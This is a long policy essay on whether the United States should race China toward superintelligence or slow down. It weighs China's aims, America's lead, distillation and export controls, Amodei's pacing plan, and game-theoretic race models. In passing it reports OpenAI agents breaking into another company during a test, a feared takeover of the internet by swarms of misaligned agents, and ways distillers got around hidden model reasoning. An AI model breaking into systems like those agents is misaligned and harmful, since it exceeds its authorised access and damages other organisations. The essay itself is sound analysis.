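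This is a good reason to watch China closely and keep American research strong, but a weaker reason to hurry towards superintelligence, because hurrying may persuade China to use its capabilities to pursue superintelligence too. China can apply the same reasoning to the United States. If intentions don't count, Chinese planners should ignore American promises and prepare for whatever American AI could do to them.

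### How Chinese commentators saw the slowdown debate

Chinese commentators already distrust American promises of restraint. In September 2026, the Party-owned newspaper *Global Times* interviewed several experts after Amodei asked the industry to slow down and Johnson ruled out a moratorium. The experts said both sides wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

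Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies were nervous because Chinese models were improving fast. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he told the paper. American conservatives at the National Institute for Public Policy suspect that China also wants others to slow down while it continues.

Ma's suspicion has some basis. In his essay, Amodei asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and for action against Chinese laboratories that train on the output of American models. A proposal to slow down that also makes it harder for China to catch up could easily look like a trick to Beijing. Americans who want a joint slowdown may have to separate it from export controls, or explain what China would get in return.

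*Global Times* is a nationalist paper, and its choice of experts is better evidence of the Party's message than of private debates among Chinese leaders. The foreign ministry was less hostile. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised fear-mongering and "vicious competition" and called for the open, inclusive development of AI, but he didn't say whether China would slow down.

### Would China be more careless?

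A Chinese lead would also be worse than an American one if China handled dangerous technology less carefully. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, compares the two countries in four areas where AI may change the world: war, the power of governments, genetic engineering and catastrophic accidents.

The paper argues that American policy is most coherent, of the four areas, on war, where the United States calls for appropriate human judgement in the use of AI. It also argues that China has a worrying advantage on government power. China has built surveillance tools with a large home market and sells them abroad, while democracies have been slow to develop alternatives. American companies sometimes help authoritarian governments too. The paper condemns China's record on genetics, which includes coercive control of reproduction.

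CNAS thinks China's poor safety culture is probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk, despite the government's regulations. Engineers may hide mistakes from their bosses even when the rules are strict. CNAS thinks diplomacy has little chance of changing this, and that near-equality with an uncooperative China would cause a race to the bottom. It therefore wants the United States to seek decisive technical superiority.

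The comparison looks less favourable to the United States after 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test and Trump said that "negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers of AI. This doesn't prove that Chinese laboratories are safer, since outsiders know less about their accidents. But a race is hard to justify on the grounds that Americans will be careful, because racing gives them reasons to be less careful.

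CNAS also notes that many developing countries dislike American talk of existential danger. They suspect that rich countries will use safety rules to keep them from benefiting from AI, and China has encouraged that suspicion. The report recommends that the United States talk less abroad about risk, which may win customers but would make it harder to agree on safety rules.

### If America wins

Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence able to defeat China would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home. They say that to win, the United States would have to avoid three dangers: war, loss of control, and the concentration of power. If it had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each one, it would have about a 51 per cent chance of avoiding all three.

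Aschenbrenner's fear of soldiers and police who never refuse an order applies to the United States too. In October 1973, Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations caused an uproar that helped end Nixon's presidency. An AI system that ran investigations, wrote legal orders and controlled police drones might carry out whatever a president ordered.

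The person giving the orders might also be a company's chief executive. A firm with the only superintelligence could become better than any government agency at hacking, persuasion and making money, and officials would depend on the firm to explain what it had built. Whoever wins may not be wise. Niall Ferguson, in a 2026 Hoover Institution paper, describes the leaders of the companies and the two superpowers as "of mixed quality", which he calls an understatement.

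Defenders of an American lead can answer that the United States has courts, elections, a free press and a Congress that controls spending. These checks have restrained presidents in a crisis before. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him in June 1952 and he returned the mills. The United States also has several leading AI companies, so one might be able to expose or resist another's abuses. Allies could object too, and some have leverage. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

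This reply is convincing as long as the lead is modest. Truman obeyed the court because he accepted its authority and because he needed the cooperation of others who accepted it. A president or an executive with a decisive advantage might need cooperation from far fewer people. Allies would also lose their leverage if a superintelligence could design a replacement for ASML's machines.

Secrecy would make it harder for institutions to act in time. Most members of Congress voted to fund the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was for, and Truman learned the details only after he became president. Katzke and Futerman fear that a race would encourage the same secrecy and leave the public no chance to decide who should control the system. Congress could require that several officials approve its most dangerous uses, and developers could train it to refuse illegal orders. But those safeguards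 need to be ready before the system is, and a race leaves less time to build them.

American leaders still face much stronger checks than Chinese leaders do. Chinese courts answer to the Party, and no election can remove Xi. An American leader who wanted unchecked power would have to defeat institutions that still work. An American lead is therefore more likely to leave people free, at least in America, but that isn't guaranteed.

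### What allies and middle powers want

Foreigners can't vote in American elections, so American democracy protects them less than it protects Americans. Britain, for example, shared its nuclear research with the United States during the Second World War and expected the cooperation to continue, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of it. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

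Triolo expects something similar with AI. As American laboratories keep more of their work secret, he thinks allied governments will find it harder to tell how close anyone is to AGI. They could have little say in how fast the race goes but still face its consequences, including an attack on Taiwan.

Many countries would rather not choose a side. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their digital infrastructure* (2025) notes that Washington seems to want countries to choose quickly between American and Chinese technology, while many have spent decades keeping good relations with both powers. India or Malaysia might buy American chips for one data centre and run a Chinese model in another.

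Freely available models make this easier. According to oiip, an Austrian research institute, open-source models regularly catch up with the leaders within months, which gives smaller countries access to advanced AI. While this continues, these countries have less to fear from either superpower's lead, but the danger to them would be much greater if the best models became secret and far more capable.

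*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on countries that could lean either way, describes the world's AI rules as fragmented and unrepresentative, especially because of the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. A country with little influence over the rules may not care much which superpower writes them.

America's closest allies in Asia and the Pacific care whether the United States or China leads. Japan depends on American forces that a dominant China might push out, and Australia has committed to buying nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS pact with Britain and the United States. In *We want to know what China wants*, published in Pearls and Irritations, an Australian commentator takes Kang's argument seriously but warns that it doesn't mean Beijing is peaceful or that anyone should simply trust it. If China leads instead of the United States, Taiwan could lose its self-government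 and be occupied.

### How much worse would a Chinese lead be?

The evidence on China's aims makes losing look less harmful if AI gives the leader only a modest advantage. Americans would probably face more Chinese pressure in Asia, more hacking and less influence over other countries. Taiwan would face the greatest danger, and the evidence is not very reassuring there, because Doshi and Kang agree that Beijing wants the island.

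That evidence is much less useful if a lead would be decisive. Both accounts describe a China that other countries can resist, and Chinese leaders might want more if nobody could stop them, as might American leaders. Suppose a decisive Chinese lead had a 50 per cent chance of bringing lasting tyranny to the United States, and a decisive American lead had a 15 per cent chance of bringing something equally bad. Losing the race instead of winning it would then add 35 percentage points to the risk, not 50.

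Those numbers are invented, and someone who trusts American institutions more would lower the second one. An American would still have a strong reason to prefer an American lead. But the 15 per cent is part of the risk of racing and winning, and people who compare Chinese tyranny with a perfectly safe American victory leave it out.

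## Would slowing down give China the lead?

An American who fears a Chinese lead could still support slower progress if slowing down didn't give China the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both assume that it would. If they are wrong, reducing one risk conflicts much less with reducing the other, because the United States could spend more time on safety and still be ahead. Whether it could do so depends on how far behind China is and how much of China's progress comes from American work.

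### How far behind China is

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States in AI, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies so closely. The first figure draws on the research institute Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours compares scores on dozens of tests and finds that China's best models do about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier.

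People with a stake in the answer give a wider range. David Sacks has put the lead at six to nine months. Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wants to sell China more chips, has said that China is "just nanoseconds behind".

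Epoch dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead for this reason.

But the gap can also be smaller than average in the skills that matter most. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. Most AI research and most hacking are software work, so a country that was seven months behind on average might be less far behind in both.

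The gap also changes from month to month. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Aqib Zakaria said on ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that it had made everyone in American AI "a little bit afraid", because the United States had seemed to be pulling further ahead.

The gap in computing power is much larger. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Colin Kahl's figures implied a ratio of seven to one, but he was comparing all American companies with all Chinese ones. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that a 16-fold advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, but the actual lead is about half that.

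### How China keeps up

China makes up much of the difference by fast following, or catching up cheaply by copying, buying, stealing or learning from the leader's work. ChinaTalk compares this to cycling close behind another rider to face less wind.

The best-known method is distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. It may collect millions of them, along with any reasoning it can see. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, mostly to learn software engineering and other long tasks. IFP estimates that distillation shortens China's lag by about 6.5 months, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The estimate is rough because it relies on a few published experiments, such as those DeepSeek ran with its R1 model.

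Followers save money in other ways too. American laboratories pay high prices for new training data and simulated tasks for models to practise on, which often cost far less a few months later. Chinese engineers can read about a promising technique in a blog post and skip the experiments that failed. Spies can steal research or a finished model. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that the total benefit of following closely is worth slightly more than 6.5 months.

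Chinese engineers have also made their own discoveries. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan explained that a shortage of chips and capital has forced Chinese companies to find more efficient methods. For instance, they rely heavily on "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only part of a model for each piece of text. ChinaTalk doubts that these discoveries explain why the gap is so small, because American companies can copy them too, and laboratories with more chips can run more experiments.

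American companies have begun to make distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in fewer than 1 per cent. If these defences last, Chinese progress will slow even if American progress doesn't.

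These protections may not last, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers have to see which files the model edits and which tests it runs.

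### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

Export controls are the main reason China has so little computing power. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only ASML builds. Since December 2024 American rules have also banned selling China the very fast memory that AI chips need. China can't make enough of this memory itself, and Huawei could use Chinese memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

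But China doesn't have to make the chips it uses, and 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Some of the trade is legal. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, one of the company's best chips, but Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect domestic chipmakers. Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are normally used for games and design and fall just below the export limits.

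Some of the trade is illegal. One network replaced the Nvidia labels on advanced chips with those of an invented brand, and smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth.

Renting is a bigger source than either. American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let the same companies rent them abroad. Tencent has a deal with Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, though most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

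Washington has been closing these gaps piecemeal. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an emergency fix for a loophole involving overseas subsidiaries but left open a gap involving chip foundries, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, an interview with Chris McGuire. The November 2026 restrictions also cover rented chips. Their effect will depend on enforcement, which has worked before. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

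In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. But Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) points out that export controls give Chinese policymakers a reason to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on other countries. Controls that hold China back in 2027 might therefore help it in 2037, which matters much less to someone who expects the race to end within five years than to someone who thinks it has no end.

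### Two ways to slow down

ChinaTalk considers two policies the United States might adopt. The first would limit what companies use to improve their models, such as computing power or AI that does AI research. The second would let companies keep building but require them to test each new model longer before release.

Limits on computing power would shorten the American lead less than most people expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. By IFP's figures, a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If American laboratories gave up half their computing power, they would lose those three months once, then improve about as fast as before as long as they kept adding chips at the usual rate. Selling China enough chips to double its computing power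 would shorten the lead by the same three months. An official who says that every month counts should be equally alarmed by both policies, yet Sacks wanted to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales.

A cap that stopped American computing power from growing would set the United States back much more, because the loss would increase every month. Strict limits on using AI for research would also set it back much more, if AI is the reason American progress is now so fast.

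The American lead after T months is L − (c − s)T, where L is the lead at the start, s is American speed and c is Chinese speed, with 1 as the present pace. Suppose the United States starts 6.5 months ahead and halves its speed for a year while China keeps its present pace. The lead falls to 6.5 − (1 − 0.5) × 12 = 0.5 months. If China slows to 0.75 because it has less to copy, the lead falls only to 3.5 months.

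IFP's estimates imply that Chinese companies would be 13 months behind the United States if they worked alone, and that copying brings them 6.5 months closer. If the United States spent a year at half speed, it would make six months of progress while China's own work made 12, so without copying the gap would narrow from 13 months to seven. If copying still closed 6.5 months of that gap, China would be half a month behind. If copying instead closed half of the gap, as it does now, China would be 3.5 months behind. The second assumption is more plausible, because a follower that has nearly caught up has little left to copy.

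ChinaTalk, without using this formula, similarly expects the United States to lose a sizable part of its lead, but not all of it, if inputs are limited. That conclusion is weaker if China copies less than IFP thinks, because if China relies mostly on its own work, it would keep advancing while the United States slowed.

Delaying releases might not shrink the American lead. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer for a new model to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap, counting unreleased models, would probably stay the same and might widen. American companies would lose some sales, but their customers wouldn't necessarily switch to Chinese models.

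As ChinaTalk acknowledges, though, delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of AI's capabilities. It gives testers more time and keeps dangerous models away from criminals, but a company could still lose control of a model in its own laboratory, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Delays also do little to stop spies, who can steal a model before it is released. And keeping models hidden for longer would add to the uncertainty that Kreps considers dangerous.

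Most of the safety rules under discussion would slow companies far less than either policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that they would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, while America has ten times as much computing power as China. That is a good answer to people who oppose safety testing because of China, but it doesn't apply to a proposal to halve the speed of progress.

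### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger, but he still wants American companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says two things convinced him. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He thinks this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He worries that within six to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable but equally badly aligned agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

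Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act effectively on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from today's models. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, not to stop training them.

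His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Every leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed itself to this.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help, since competition law can forbid rivals to make such agreements.
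3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four possible levels of coordination with China from Amodei's essay, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet missiles.

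Amodei gives two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. He expects Chinese projects to run risks of losing control of AI that American companies are "carefully preventing", and he thinks China could dominate democracies militarily even if it kept control. The first reason fits badly with the rest of his essay, because he wants to slow down partly because OpenAI failed to prevent this kind of danger, and he admits that Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

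Amodei's fear of China limits how much of a slowdown he would support. As Bauschard reports, he thinks democracies can slow only by the lead their companies hold over Chinese projects. If China keeps up its present speed, a lead of 6.5 months allows only 6.5 extra months for safety, much less than the year or two he hopes for. In the illustrative example, two years at half speed would give researchers an extra year, but the United States would end only half a month ahead, even if China slowed to three-quarters speed. Four years at those speeds would give researchers two extra years and put China more than five months ahead.

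The curbs on chips and distillation that made Chinese commentators suspicious are meant to solve this problem. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that Amodei also asks Washington to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also lists better protection against model theft. Amodei believes these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period in which he expects AI to matter most to world politics. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes both this prediction and Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator who finds it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

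Slowing both countries can widen the gap between them if China slows more. But Amodei's third step needs China's consent, and the measures that slow China make that consent harder to get.

He also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips and couldn't learn from Claude. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told *Global Times* that technology companies have strong incentives to make AI sound more powerful and dangerous than it is. Amodei has since accepted at least a small commercial disadvantage. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and for longer if safety work was going badly. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 per cent that day.

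Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead that Amodei estimates American companies have over China. But a six-week delay by one company doesn't shorten the American lead by that much, because OpenAI or Google can carry on. The lead would shrink by the full six weeks if all the American companies delayed.

In a second essay, published with that announcement, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He also backs three bills on chips. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, supports those bills and puts the American lead as larger than Amodei does, especially if China had to advance the frontier by itself.

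### Would China wait?

A follower that sees the leader slow down may speed up. The New Indian Express explains this objection with a mathematical model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In the model, two players decide whether to race based on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad a loss of control would be, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Under some conditions both prefer to pause, and under others both race. In the case closest to Amodei's fears, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to overtake it.

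According to the newspaper, the follower in this model stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The newspaper criticises Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. The criticism is fair if the aim is to change what China wants, but chips also determine how fast China can go. A government with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power can't go very fast just because it wants to.

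Chinese companies would need a source for that extra speed, and there is little sign that they are holding back now. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his skills within a year. Liu wrote that if he slacked off, other companies' models would develop anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". His reasoning suggests that some Chinese researchers might welcome a slowdown that everyone joined. But Liu distrusts American companies, especially Anthropic, so he probably wouldn't slow down if Amodei asked him to.

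A joint slowdown would also face the verification problems that Vaynman and Volpe describe. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that an agreement would therefore slow only the United States.

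This is a serious objection to relying on a treaty, particularly one that limits how fast AI improves itself. It is a weaker objection to the United States slowing down alone, and only as much as its lead allows, because that plan already assumes China won't slow down voluntarily.

### What if the lead is smaller than it looks?

Slowing down by the size of the lead requires knowing how large the lead is. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Bauschard asks which ability the lead refers to, since one country's AI could be better at mathematics and the other's at hacking. A rival might also keep its best model secret, as American companies often do.

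Small errors in estimating the US lead matter. If the United States halved its speed for a year and China slowed to three-quarters of its speed, a nine-month lead would shrink to six months, but a three-month lead would disappear. The estimates vary so much, and leave out so much, that nobody can rule out either starting lead.

The errors may not favour China, however. Counting unreleased models adds to the American lead, and scarce chips make it harder for China to build a far better model in secret. Computing power is also easier to estimate than capability, and the United States has a large advantage in every estimate. The uncertainty is a stronger argument against committing to a years-long slowdown than against slowing down at all. Three months at half speed would shorten the American lead by at most a month and a half if China kept to its present pace, and the government could then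 compare the newest models again before deciding whether to continue.

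## How the two risks can be compared

To choose between racing and slowing down, a government has to estimate how much its choice would change each risk and how bad each outcome would be. It can then work out how bad losing would have to be for racing to make sense. This calculation is simple for one country acting alone, but harder once its rival can react.

### One country's break-even point

Suppose the United States treats China's behaviour as fixed. Let "catastrophe" mean either a great-power war or a disastrous loss of control. Racing is the better choice only if:

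(drop in the chance of losing) × (cost of losing) > (rise in the chance of catastrophe) × (cost of catastrophe)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing would cut the United States' chance of losing from 30 per cent to 15 per cent but raise the chance of catastrophe from 3 per cent to 8 per cent. Because the first risk falls by 15 percentage points and the second rises by 5, racing would be worthwhile only if losing were more than a third as bad as a catastrophe. It would therefore make sense to someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be half as bad as a nuclear war, but not to someone who thinks it would be a tenth as bad.

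The comparison depends only on how much racing changes each risk. If racing cut the chance of losing from 60 per cent to 45 and raised the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 25, it would still break even if losing were a third as bad as catastrophe. Anyone who argues for racing because China will probably win, or against it because AI will probably kill us, therefore also needs to show how much racing would change those probabilities.

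Changing one number at a time shows how sensitive the answer is:

| Assumption | Drop in the chance of losing | Rise in the chance of catastrophe | Losing must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15 points | 5 points | 33% of a catastrophe |
| Racing works very well | 25 points | 5 points | 20% |
| China responds by racing harder | 5 points | 5 points | 100% |
| Racing adds little danger | 15 points | 1 point | 7% |
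| Racing adds a lot of danger | 15 points | 15 points | 100% |

The harm from losing usually matters even more than these probabilities, because people disagree about it so widely. Losing export markets to China might do less than a hundredth of the harm of a nuclear war, while permanent tyranny might be about as bad as one. The difference depends mostly on whether a lead in AI would be decisive.

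The harm of losing must also be measured as the difference between a Chinese lead and an American one. In the earlier invented example, losing a decisive race instead of winning it added 35 percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny. If tyranny is as bad as a catastrophe, the expected harm of losing is 35 per cent of a catastrophe, which barely passes the test in the original example. If a lead has only a one in five chance of being decisive, that falls to 7 per cent, plus any harm from an ordinary defeat.

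A higher chance that a lead is decisive gives China's leaders a stronger reason to attack, so any change to that chance should come with a new estimate of the danger of racing. Suppose the chance rises from one in five to three in five, so that losing is 21 per cent as bad as a catastrophe instead of 7 per cent. If the leaders' fear raised the danger that racing adds from 5 points to 15, the break-even point would triple as well, and the case for racing would be no better than before. Katzke and Futerman's trap is an extreme version of this.

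The formula also shows why sensible officials might accept a frightening risk of catastrophe. If they thought losing the race was exactly as bad as a catastrophe, they would accept a rise of up to 15 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe to cut the chance of losing by 15 points. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

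### When China can choose too

The best choice for the United States depends partly on what China does. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models this as a game between two countries. Both choose at the same time whether to keep a baseline pace or to accelerate and put less effort into managing risk. Exactly one of them builds AGI first.

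The winner of the race gets a payoff A and the loser gets a smaller payoff B. If both sides go at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, because a war or an uncontrolled AI would hurt both.

Let A be 100, B be 20, x be one in four and c be 10. (These numbers are only for illustration.) If neither country accelerates, each can expect 60, the average of 100 and 20. A country that accelerates alone can expect 80 minus the cost of 10, and the one it leaves behind can expect 40 minus 10. The table gives the American payoff first:

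| | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **United States: baseline** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **United States: accelerated** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets more by accelerating, and the same is true for China. So both accelerate and get 50 each, though they would have had 60 each if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

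In general, both countries race if (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c. The left side is the temptation to accelerate while the other country holds back, which is 20 in this example. An agreement to share the benefits of AGI would reduce this temptation by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. Anything that gave a careful country a better chance of winning would also reduce it. If the loser's payoff rose from 20 to 70, the temptation would fall to 7.5. Since c is 10, a country would then do better to hold back when the other does.

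Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and until it does, the countries earn money from ordinary AI. If that chance is 10 per cent, holding back works in this example as long as it earns each country at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, holding back has to earn at least 10 more. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may be hard to sustain even now, because companies that hurry new models to market often earn more than careful ones.

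### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose the shared cost is 30 instead of 10. If neither country accelerates, each still gets 60. A country that accelerates alone now gets only 50, so it does better by holding back as long as its rival does. But if the rival accelerates, holding back earns 10 and accelerating earns 30. RAND calls this a coordination game, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. Their own payoffs, again with the American one first, are:

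| | China: cooperate | China: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **United States: cooperate** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States: defect** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country cooperates by not building superintelligence and defects by racing to build it. Each country prefers that neither race, and races only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman think this is the right model because they consider a race so dangerous that even winning it alone is worse than not having one. RAND's model would lead to the same conclusion if c were large enough. The two papers differ more in their estimates of how dangerous a race would be than in their accounts of how governments reason.

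The payoffs also determine how much each country must trust the other before it should hold back. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that China will too. In the RAND game, the chance has to be greater than the temptation divided by the shared cost. With a temptation of 20 and a shared cost of 30, the threshold is 67 per cent. If the temptation stays at 20, a shared cost of 200 lowers the threshold to 10 per cent, and with a shared cost of 10 no amount of trust is enough.

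Spies, inspectors and public promises can all build trust. Katzke and Futerman suggest that one country could commit to restraint on condition that the other does the same. A president who announced such a commitment would lose credibility by breaking it, but the two admit this is a fairly weak guarantee.

In the RAND game, a country that expects its rival to race should always race too, because it faces the full danger either way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a much more pessimistic theory on this point. If a disaster would ruin both countries whichever of them caused it, waiting offers no protection, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to wait. Each country launches its AI even when it expects the result to be bad on average. Tan calls these cases the "suicide region" and finds that the region grows as the possible disaster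 gets worse.

Tan says his conclusion differs from RAND's because the countries in RAND's analysis choose before a race begins, while those in his are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate. He proposes sharing the prize or making whoever launches a dangerous system liable for the damage. Liability might restrain companies, but no court could force a superpower to pay damages.

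Tan's result depends on the danger being the same whether one country races or two. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, examines that assumption in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), which considers two parties deciding whether to let AI start improving itself. He finds that they face a prisoner's dilemma in a case where their risks add up, and a stag hunt (another name for a trust dilemma) in a case where they don't.

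RAND's numbers show why. Suppose a race between two countries exposes each of them to a danger of 30. If one racer alone would cause all of that danger, we get the trust dilemma above. If each racer causes 15, a country that accelerates alone faces a danger of only 15 for a gain of 20, so both will race. But if each racer causes 25, holding back is better whatever the rival does, because the danger a second racer adds outweighs its chance of winning. Anyone who argues that the United States must race because China will race therefore has to show that a second reckless project would add little danger.

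### More rivals and more information

A country may also be racing against more than one rival, and it may know a lot or very little about their progress. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how many precautions to take. Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The more precautions the winner took, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

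Hostility matters too, because a team that hates its rivals will take bigger risks to beat them. At the highest level of "enmity" in the model, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Suppose there are two such teams, cutting corners can help about as much as skill, and neither team knows its own skill or its rival's. The formulas then give a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance is 80 per cent. With two teams and half as much enmity, neither has any reason to cut corners, and the chance is zero.

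Knowing each other's skill usually makes the race more dangerous, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind cuts corners on safety to stay ahead. This knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent when two teams are at their most hostile, and from zero to 42 per cent when they are half as hostile.

However, adding teams can reduce the danger if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only unskilled teams take risks, and they become less likely to win as more teams join. These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on how the model represents the trade-off between safety and speed.

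This may be compatible with Sarah Kreps's case for openness, though the two seem to conflict, because a government's response depends on what it learns about its rival. A government may hurry if it learns that its rival is three weeks behind, but it has less reason to hurry if it learns that the rival has stopped training a dangerous model. Inspectors might therefore do more good by reporting whether each country is keeping to an agreed limit than by publishing how good its models are.

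People playing a simplified race also seem to care a lot about who is ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round, so players did not know when it would end. A president who hears that China has overtaken the United States may feel a similar pressure, although governments have more advisers and more to lose than the players did.

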